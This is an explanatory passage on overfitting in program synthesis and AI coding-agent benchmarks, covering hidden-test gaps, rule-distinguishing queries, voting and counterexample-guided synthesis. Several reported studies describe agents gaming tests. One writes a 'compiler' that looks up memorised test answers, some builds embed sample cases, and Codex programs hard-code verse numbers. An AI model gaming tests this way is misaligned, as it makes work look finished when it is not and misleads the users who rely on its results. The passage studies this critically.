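The researchers next let the models revise the fixes that had failed the model-written test, for up to 15 rounds. With Claude, 22 more fixes passed that test after revision, but 14 of them failed the hidden or existing tests. This raised Claude's overall failure rate to 25.5%, and GPT-4o's rose to 35.9%. Eight of Claude's 22 revised fixes were correct, but one of those had been correct before revision and two other fixes went from correct to wrong, so the net gain was five correct fixes.

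In one report about Django, a framework for building websites, a page displayed the value `{"foo": "bar"}` with single quotation marks, as Python writes it, although the JSON data format requires double ones. The model-written test checked only this value, and the revised fix passed. But for any value that can't be written as JSON, the revised fix showed the placeholder for an empty field. The hidden test included such a value and required the page to display it in Python's notation.

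Hiding the model-written test and telling Claude only whether it had passed did not help much. Eighteen more fixes began to pass the test, but 13 of them were wrong. In another experiment, the researchers showed the models the project's real tests for the new behaviour. Of the fixes that passed those tests, 5.8% of Claude's and 11.3% of GPT-4o's broke something that had worked before.

A model-written test can also be wrong and reject good code. In *SWEPatchTest* (2026), the set-up that scored highest at detecting faulty fixes (89%) accepted only 50% of the correct ones. Revising code to satisfy a faulty test can make the code worse.

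*Think Through a Bottleneck* (Zhu, 2026) describes models that respond to a failed ARC example by adding a special case for particular coordinates. In Zhu's alternative, the model keeps a written rule, revises it after a failure and then rewrites the program from scratch. Each stage runs in a separate conversation, without the discarded reasoning from earlier ones. On the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 60.6% in a single run with this method, compared with 51.9% when it revised the code directly. The process still stops as soon as the program fits every shown example, so the new grid remains the only held-out check.

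### Larger projects

Two benchmarks from 2026 showed much bigger gaps when agents built whole systems. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) has 30 tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and the hidden tests combined them. For example, an agent building a database could see separate tests for joining tables and grouping rows, while a hidden test required both in one query.

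All the agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between scores on visible and hidden tests tended to be wider on larger projects, and among the worst tenth of runs it grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code. Giving agents more steps did not reliably close the gap. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up answers to memorised test inputs.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, asked coding agents to build other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. In the ten tasks that started from scratch, the builder saw a written requirement and two sample cases, and the researchers scored the result on six others. Eleven builds finished with at least 90 points out of 100 on the sample cases but averaged 9.9 on the other six. One of these builds had the two sample cases written into its code.

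That gap reflects more than overfitting. The researchers chose the held-out cases to cover parts of the requirement that the samples left out. Across all the builds, more than half of the held-out runs they traced failed basic checks, mostly because the program crashed or ran out of time.

Another set of tasks, in which builders improved an existing agent, gives a fairer comparison because the visible and held-out cases came from the same pool. Scores rose by an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the held-out ones. Part of this gap arose because the benchmark also used the visible cases to select the highest-scoring version, which favoured lucky scores. But builders also fitted their agents to those cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, used keywords to send each task to instructions written for the visible categories. Its agent gained 59.4 points on the visible cases and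 lost 15.1 on the held-out ones.

Removing the sample cases lowered held-out scores. In a further experiment with three builds per condition, the average score for PDF translation was 0 with no sample cases, 34 with two and 33 with four. For turning documents into slides, the averages were 4, 34 and 15. Scores varied a lot between builds, so the fall from 34 to 15 may be chance, but having two sample cases clearly helped.

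### Telling agents about a held-out set

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) compared agents working with and without a held-out set. The task was to write a program that uses an imperfect automatic transcript to identify which verses of the Quran a person recited. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each made three attempts, measuring their progress on 258 recordings. The score counts errors, so lower is better, and a program that does nothing scores 2.0.

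At first, the agents were scored on the same recordings they worked with, and each failure report included the correct verses. Codex's average error was 0.007 and Claude's was 0.078. But Codex's three programs had 19, 39 and 41 verse numbers written directly into the code, most of them memorised answers, while Claude's programs had none.

For the second study, the researchers made four changes:

1. They kept back 107 of the recordings.
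2. They removed the correct verses from the failure reports.
3. They told both agents that a held-out set existed and that memorised answers would not carry over.
4. They isolated each attempt so that an agent could not read earlier work.

The memorised answers disappeared from all three Codex programs. The four changes happened at the same time, so the study can't show how much of this was due to telling the agents. Removing the correct verses from the reports also took away what Codex had been copying.

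Codex had the better general method. On the main parts of the score, identifying the verses and dividing the transcript between them, its held-out error averaged 0.085 and Claude's averaged 0.121. Codex did much better on the recordings it worked with than on the held-out ones, but the extra tuning seems to have done no harm. So a program that contains memorised answers may also contain a good rule, and only the held-out cases can show how good that rule is.

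One Codex program scored badly overall because it classified a non-recitation as a recitation. The held-out set had only two non-recitations, so this one mistake added 0.5 to the error. Even if the program had classified both correctly, its true error rate on such recordings could have been as high as 78%, by the calculation above.

### When a gap has another cause

In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. On the 21 tasks where the researchers could score the provided and hidden cases in the same way, models averaged 18 points higher on the provided cases. The researchers warn against treating every such gap as overfitting.

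Scores on the provided and hidden cases can differ because the hidden cases are harder or deliberately of another kind, because the provided cases come with their answers, or because of differences in scoring or random variation. The gap averaged 10.6 points where the provided cases were drawn in the same way as the hidden ones, 20.9 where they came with their answers, and 23.8 where they differed by design. Two tasks that required a method to work on new machines or in new regions had gaps of 67 and 70 points.

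As a control, the researchers score a fixed reference design on the same two sets of cases. If the reference also does worse on the hidden cases, that much of the agents' drop probably comes from the cases or the scoring. Only the rest of the drop could be due to overfitting.

They report this comparison for one task, designing concrete buildings, with six models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents' gap was 0.107 larger than that of the best-known designs (95% interval 0.019 to 0.187). About half of this excess was associated with building size, which counted for more in the hidden set, so overfitting could explain only about 0.05 of the 0.107.

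The control needs a reference whose scores would differ if one set of tests were harder than the other. SpecBench's reference program for each task passes every visible and hidden test. This shows that the hidden tests can be passed, but not whether they are harder than the visible ones. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap between visible and hidden scores as *reward hacking*, meaning that the agent gained points without doing what the user wanted. But an agent that honestly tried to build the system and failed to make its parts work together would produce the same kind of gap.

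In OWE-Bench, scores on the provided cases were still useful for choosing between attempts. Picking the best of eight attempts by that score raised the hidden score by 6.4 points over a random pick, about half the gain from always picking the attempt with the highest hidden score. The provided cases were less reliable for predicting whether software would work at all, since about one software attempt in seven passed every check on them but scored zero on the hidden cases.

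Checking more carefully against the same cases did not help. Cole and colleagues took 192 finished solutions to two of the tasks and gave new runs of the same models another hour to improve them. They did this twice for each solution, once with a plain instruction and once with an instruction to test every change on the provided cases and keep the original if nothing did better. With the second instruction, the models resubmitted the original unchanged in 18% of runs instead of 3%, but the average score on the hidden cases was practically the same with both instructions. In 92 of the 384 runs, the solution's score on the hidden cases fell, and in 80 of those its score on the provided cases stayed the same or rose.

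## Comparing rival rules before choosing one

A solver can keep several rules that fit the examples, look for an input on which they disagree, and ask for the correct answer to that input before choosing a rule. A held-out case, by contrast, tests one rule after the solver has chosen it.

If the solver has noticed that "take the first", "take the largest" and "take the only number above 6" all fit the three lists, asking about [2, 6, 4] will rule out at least two of them. People with a single rule in mind tend to test cases that fit it, but someone who compares two rules can see which cases would give different answers.

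### Choosing the question

A computer can carry out most of the method:

1. Collect rules that fit every shown example.
2. Run all of them on many possible inputs.
3. For each input, group the rules by the output they give.
4. Choose the input whose largest group is smallest.
5. Ask for the correct output for that input, and discard every rule that gives a different one.
6. Repeat until one rule is left, or until no input separates those that remain.

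Two more rules fit the three lists: "take the larger of the first two numbers" and "take the larger of the first and last". With five candidates, some questions are much better than others:

| New list | First | Largest | Larger of first two | Larger of first and last | Only number above 6 | Most rules that could remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [5, 1, 4] | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | no answer | 4 |
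| [3, 5, 8] | 3 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| [2, 6, 4] | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | no answer | 2 |

The solver should ask about [2, 6, 4]. If the answer is 6, "take the largest" and "take the larger of the first two" both remain, and the solver can tell them apart by asking about [3, 5, 8]. Any other answer in that row leaves only one rule.

For a yes-or-no question, the best split is half and half. Suppose the filing clerk knows that signatures don't matter, that the rule is a conjunction, and that an urgent, paid, foreign folder goes in the top drawer. The rule may require or ignore each of those three features, so eight rules are possible. If they are equally likely, the clerk can find the right one with three even splits:

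1. Ask about a folder that is paid and foreign but not urgent. Four of the eight rules require urgency, so either answer leaves four.
2. Ask about one that is urgent and foreign but unpaid, which leaves two.
3. Ask about one that is urgent and paid but domestic, which leaves one.

It would be a poor choice to ask first about a folder that isn't urgent, paid or foreign. Only the rule "everything goes in the top drawer" predicts a yes, so the likely answer, no, would eliminate just that rule. A clerk eliminating one rule at a time would need 4.4 questions on average and might need seven. With a million rules, the clerk would need about half a million questions on average, compared with about 20 if each answer eliminated half the remaining rules.

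If some rules are more plausible than others, the solver should choose a question that splits the total probability evenly, rather than one that splits the number of rules evenly. For example, if one rule has half the probability, a question that separates it from all the others is an even split.

### When the intended rule is missing

The method can only choose among the rules the solver has collected. Suppose the intended rule is "take the larger of the first two", but the solver has thought only of "take the first" and "take the largest". The setter's answer for [2, 6, 4] is 6, so the solver keeps "take the largest", which is wrong on [3, 5, 8].

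Sometimes the answer rules out both candidates, and the solver knows that a rule is missing. For example, if the intended rule is "take the larger of the first and last", the setter answers 4, which matches neither candidate.

Comparing candidate rules can't reveal an error they all share. A language model might write fifty programs for the three lists that look different but all return the first number. Because the programs give the same answer for every list, the solver has no reason to ask about [2, 6, 4], and all fifty are wrong if the intended rule is "take the largest".

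### Spreadsheets that learn from examples

*Programming by example* means giving a computer some inputs and their outputs and having it find a program that fits them. A well-known case is FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel. The user types the result they want for a row or two, and FlashFill works out a rule and fills in the rest of the column.

*Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes the method behind FlashFill. The method searches a small text-manipulation language for programs that fit the user's examples, typically in a fraction of a second, and can rank the programs it finds. FlashFill uses the one ranked most likely, so its user may never learn that others also fit.

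Kumar, Guttula and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Intent Detection in User Provided Annotations for Programming by Examples Systems*, give an example of the danger:

- 07-07-1999 gives 07
- 02-02-1955 gives 02
- 10-10-2002 gives 10

In all three examples the day and the month happen to be the same, much as the first number in our lists happens to be the largest. So for 09-07-1995, the answer could be 09 or 07. Adding that date with its answer to the examples would rule out one of those answers.

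Kumar and colleagues tried a similar case on PROSE, a Microsoft system for programming by example. The examples turned ABCD_12 into 12, BDJ_535 into 535 and GE_443 into 443. The user wanted everything after the underscore, but for B_DS2345 PROSE returned 2345 instead of DS2345. Replacing the third example with one that turned GE_D443 into D443 would have ruled out "take the number after the underscore" without adding an example.

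They list five coincidences that cause such trouble. The pieces of text to extract may all have the same length, start or end at the same position, be identical, consist of the same type of character, or appear twice in the input. For example, suppose the rule must extract "Kumar" from "Mohan Kumar" and "Williams" from "Merve Williams". Both first names have five letters, so "take everything from the seventh character" fits as well as "take everything after the space". But for "Ann Lee", the seventh-character rule would return only "e".

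Some tools rely on the user's input instead of a ranking. *ValiAssist* (2026) cites two that show previews or ask for confirmation. *Interactive Program Synthesis* (2017) describes one for the FlashFill language that samples 2,000 programs from those that fit the examples, groups them, and uses the groups to choose questions for the user. Sampling keeps the work manageable but can miss the intended program.

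### How many programs fit the first example

Peleg, Shoham and Yahav (2017), in *Programming Not Only by Example*, counted the rival programs that fitted the examples given in 14 small programming tasks, such as finding the median of a list. All but one task started with a single example. Depending on the task, between 2 and 1,663 programs no longer than the intended one fitted. Six tasks had more than 100 such programs, and the other eight had 37 or fewer.

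A programmer who rejects these one at a time can be busy for a while. In one task, the program had to find the most frequent pair of neighbouring letters in a string. After each example, the system offered a program that fitted everything so far:

| New example | Program offered next |
|---|---|
| A 29-letter string gives "bd" | Take the last two letters |
| cababc gives "ab" | Take the second and third letters |
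| bcaaab gives "aa" | List the pairs, skip the first one, and take the earliest in the alphabet |
| xyzzzy gives "zz" | Count the pairs and take the most frequent |

The programmer chose each new example to rule out the program on the screen, but another wrong program then took its place. An expert who already knew the intended program instead chose examples to rule out as many other programs as possible, and reached the intended one within two to six programs on every task.

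Ordinary users did less well. Peleg and colleagues had 32 developers work on three of the tasks, and everyone could read the code of each program offered. Those who could respond only with new examples accepted a wrong program in four of the 32 sessions they finished. Those who could respond only by marking parts of the code as wanted or unwanted did so in six of 24. The difference may be due to chance, but being able to read the code did not prevent developers from accepting wrong programs.

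### Asking multiple-choice questions

A distinguishing input is useful only if someone can give the correct answer for it, which is easy for three numbers and harder for a large table or a crowded photograph. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called Socrates that lets people choose from a set of answers instead of supplying their own.

In their example, Alice wants to blur every face in her photos except her own, and supplies one edited photo. Several rules fit it, so Socrates describes an imaginary photo with three people in it. Alice is blonde and smiling, X is smiling and stands furthest left, and Y is blonde. None of them has any of the other features. The rules leave different faces clear:

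| Rule that fits Alice's photo | Faces left clear in the imaginary photo |
|---|---|
| Blur everyone except Alice | Alice |
| Blur everyone who isn't smiling | Alice and X |
| Blur everyone who isn't blonde | Alice and Y |
| Blur everyone except the person furthest left | X |

Alice then chooses between "only Alice", "Alice and X", "Alice and Y" and "none of the above". The last option covers the rule about the person furthest left. A user whose rule was missing from the candidates might also have to choose "none of the above", and a wrong rule would remain.

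Socrates builds each question in four stages:

1. It works out the conditions under which each pair of candidate programs would give different results.
2. It combines some of these conditions into one situation that separates as many pairs as possible without becoming too complicated.
3. It groups the programs by what they would do in that situation, and merges the groups into a few of roughly equal size.
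4. It finds a short description that separates each group from the others, and a language model puts the question into plain English.

The researchers tested Socrates on 157 tasks involving tables, structured data files and images. Each task began with two examples and a set of programs that fitted them. The average size of this set ranged from about 50 programs for tables to about 1,100 for image editing. Socrates found the intended program every time, after asking an average of four to six questions depending on the type of task.

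Three earlier methods did worse. SampleSy and LearnSy found the intended program in 77.5% and 76.2% of the 95 table and data tasks, and SmartLabel found it in 85.5% of the 62 image tasks. These methods choose their questions from a fixed collection of inputs and stop when the remaining programs all give the same output for each input in it. Most of their failures came from programs that gave the same outputs on the whole collection but different outputs on other inputs.

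Socrates needed about twice as many questions when it used any situation that separated two programs, instead of looking for one that separated many. Grouping the programs at random increased the number of questions by 84%.

The perfect score depended on the researchers making sure that the intended program was always among the candidates, and on a computer answering every question correctly. In a separate study, 18 computer science students answered 88.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but 64.1% of the questions that asked them to work out the output for a particular input.

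If the user answers one question wrong, the system discards the intended program. If mistakes are independent, a user with those accuracies would answer four questions in a row correctly 61% of the time with multiple choice and 17% without it. A system could lose the intended program less often by repeating a question in another form before discarding anything.

### Voting when nobody can answer

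Often the solver has a new input and nobody to ask for the correct output. One option is to run every surviving program on that input and take the most common output. Given [2, 6, 4], one of the five rules above outputs 2, two output 6, one outputs 4 and one gives no answer, so 6 wins the vote. The solver gets an answer this way without choosing a rule, and programs that work differently can produce the same output.

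Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, used voting on the original ARC puzzles when models were much weaker than they are now:

1. GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 Python programs for each puzzle.
2. It made about 3,000 attempts to repair the 12 most promising ones, after seeing what they produced on the examples.
3. The programs that reproduced every example voted on the output for the new grid.
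4. Greenblatt submitted the three outputs with the most votes.

This method solved 50% of 100 public evaluation puzzles, or 48% when limited to two submissions. ARC Prize reports that it scored 43% with 2,048 programs per puzzle.

When the programs that fitted every example produced fewer than three different outputs for a puzzle, Greenblatt included near misses in the vote, giving more weight to programs whose outputs were closer to the correct grids. But a program that returns its input unchanged can come close when most cells stay the same. Greenblatt knew that no ARC puzzle has an answer identical to its input, and rejected such outputs.

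Pourcel and colleagues let every program vote, weighting each vote by the share of examples the program got right. With three examples, a program that fits all of them has a weight of 1, and one that fits two has a weight of 2/3. Two programs that each fail one example can therefore outvote one that fits all three, if they produce the same output for the new grid. This can help when small coding errors spoil programs that are mostly right, but the winning output may not come from a rule that fits every example.

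### When the vote goes wrong

Voting works best when the wrong programs give different outputs. Suppose 30 of 100 surviving programs are right, and the other 70 are spread over 35 different outputs with two votes each. The right output wins by 30 votes to 2, although most of the programs are wrong.

If 40 of the wrong programs share a rule, that rule wins by 40 votes to 30. Sampling more programs makes the right rule less likely to win. Suppose a model writes the right rule 30% of the time and one particular wrong rule 40% of the time, and its other errors are spread across many different rules. The right rule then has about a 10% chance of winning with 100 votes, but less than one chance in 10,000 with 1,000 votes.

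Programs are quite likely to share a bias of this kind when one model writes them all. If the model tends to write `x[0]` for our three lists, "take the first" will win the vote however many programs it writes. In the Llama experiment with a false-positive rate of about 9%, a majority vote would have corrected only about half of the errors. Using several models helps only if they don't tend to write the same wrong rule.

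A close vote is still a useful warning. If 55 programs return 2 for [2, 6, 4] and 45 return 6, the user can see that two different rules fit the examples, which a single answer of 2 would hide.

### Using the choice of examples as evidence

Even when the setter can't answer questions, their choice of examples may be informative, because someone who wants to be understood will try to pick examples that point to the intended rule. Using this expectation to infer the rule is called *pragmatic inference*, after pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies what people convey beyond the literal meaning of their words.

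Vaduguru, Fried and Pu (2023), in *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers*, applied it to patterns of letters. Suppose there are two possible patterns. One is "some a's, then some b's", and the other is the same with an optional c at the end. The setter gives the example "ab", which fits both. If "ab" and "abc" are the only examples available, the reasoning goes as follows:

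1. A literal-minded solver who sees "ab" gives each pattern a probability of 1/2. After "abc", the solver would be certain of the pattern with the optional c.
2. A setter who means the pattern without a c has to show "ab".
3. A setter who means the optional c can show either string. If they choose each in proportion to how well it would inform the literal-minded solver, the weights are 1/2 and 1, so they show "ab" 1/3 of the time and "abc" 2/3 of the time.
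4. A solver who takes this into account and sees "ab" compares 1 with 1/3. The pattern without a c now has a probability of 3/4.

Like the size principle, this treats the absence of a telling example as evidence.

Doing the calculation for every possible pattern and example would take too long, so Vaduguru and colleagues trained two small neural networks to approximate it. One produced examples for a pattern, and the other guessed the pattern from examples. In each round, the researchers chose the most informative examples and trained both networks further on them.

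Eleven people then tested the guessing network and two alternatives on a total of 340 patterns, giving up to ten examples for each pattern. The network trained on informative examples was 22.8 percentage points more accurate than the one trained on random examples, a relative gain of 51%. It did about as well as the network trained on examples that people had written.

For our lists, the method gives no reason to prefer either rule. A helpful setter with either rule in mind could have included [2, 6, 4], which gives 6 under "take the largest" and 2 under "take the first". The absence of such an example counts equally against both rules. It suggests that the setter did not notice the rival rule, or did not choose the lists to be helpful.

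Examples often aren't chosen to convey anything. A programmer may just paste in the first three rows of a spreadsheet, and a solver who assumes those rows were chosen deliberately will be overconfident, as with Wason's 2-4-6 task.

### When a checker can find the failing case

Sometimes a computer can take the setter's place. This requires a *specification*, a precise statement of what counts as a correct result. A specification can exist before anyone has written a program that meets it. For "take the largest", the specification could be that the output is in the list and no number in the list exceeds it.

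*Counterexample-guided synthesis* uses a specification to correct wrong rules automatically. A learner proposes a rule that fits the examples so far. A checker then either proves that the rule meets the specification or returns an input on which it fails. That input joins the examples, and the learner tries again. On lists of three numbers, a run might go like this:

| Rule proposed | Checker's reply |
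|---|---|
| Take the first | Fails on [2, 6, 4], which should give 6 |
| Take the second | Fails on [9, 2, 4], which should give 9 |
| Take the larger of the first two | Fails on [3, 5, 8], which should give 8 |
| Take the largest | Correct on every list |

The learner overfits three times, but no wrong rule is accepted. The process takes extra rounds, and a search with a time limit may end before it finds the right rule.

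In *Overfitting in Synthesis*, Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) studied how this effect depends on the language in which the learner writes its rules. They ran five tools on 180 problems from program verification, with a limit of 30 minutes. Each problem was to find a statement about a program's variables that stays true every time the program goes round a loop and is strong enough to prove the program correct. They repeated the test with six languages, each able to express more than the last.

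Richer languages let the tools solve some new problems, but made every tool fail on problems it had solved with a smaller language. When the researchers allowed multiplication by a constant, a tool called CVC4 failed on 21 problems that it had solved without it. The results for another tool, LoopInvGen, on one problem show the effect in detail:

| Richest operation allowed | Time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
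| Testing whether two values are equal | Not solved | |
| Testing which value is greater | 0.32 seconds | 19 |
| Adding and subtracting | 2.49 seconds | 57 |
| Multiplying by a constant | 2.48 seconds | 57 |
| Multiplying variables together | 55.3 seconds | 76 |
| Any integer arithmetic | 68.0 seconds | 88 |

LoopInvGen found the same statement with the richest language as with multiplication by a constant, and that statement used only comparisons. The extra arithmetic mainly produced more wrong candidates, which fitted the examples so far but failed on the next one. Some were complicated, such as a condition involving x²y.

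Overfitting accounted for only some of the slowdowns with a richer language. Across all the problems, 67% of the slowdowns came with no change in the number of rounds, so the main cause was probably that the tool had more expressions to search. Overfitting is the likely explanation for the 27% in which the number of rounds rose.

Padhi and colleagues also proved that no learner can avoid the difficulty entirely. For any number of examples, a sufficiently rich language contains a problem that a given learner can't solve with that many, even if they are the best possible examples.

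Their remedy is to search small languages alongside large ones. The simplest version runs several copies of a tool at once, each with a different language. It improved all five tools. A second version alternates between languages within one search. With this version added, LoopInvGen was on average five times as fast as the winner of the relevant section of a 2018 competition, and it solved two problems that no competitor had.

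This works because the checker rejects any wrong rule from a small language, and the search can then continue in a larger one. Examples alone don't provide that protection, as shown by the clerk who considered only conjunctions.
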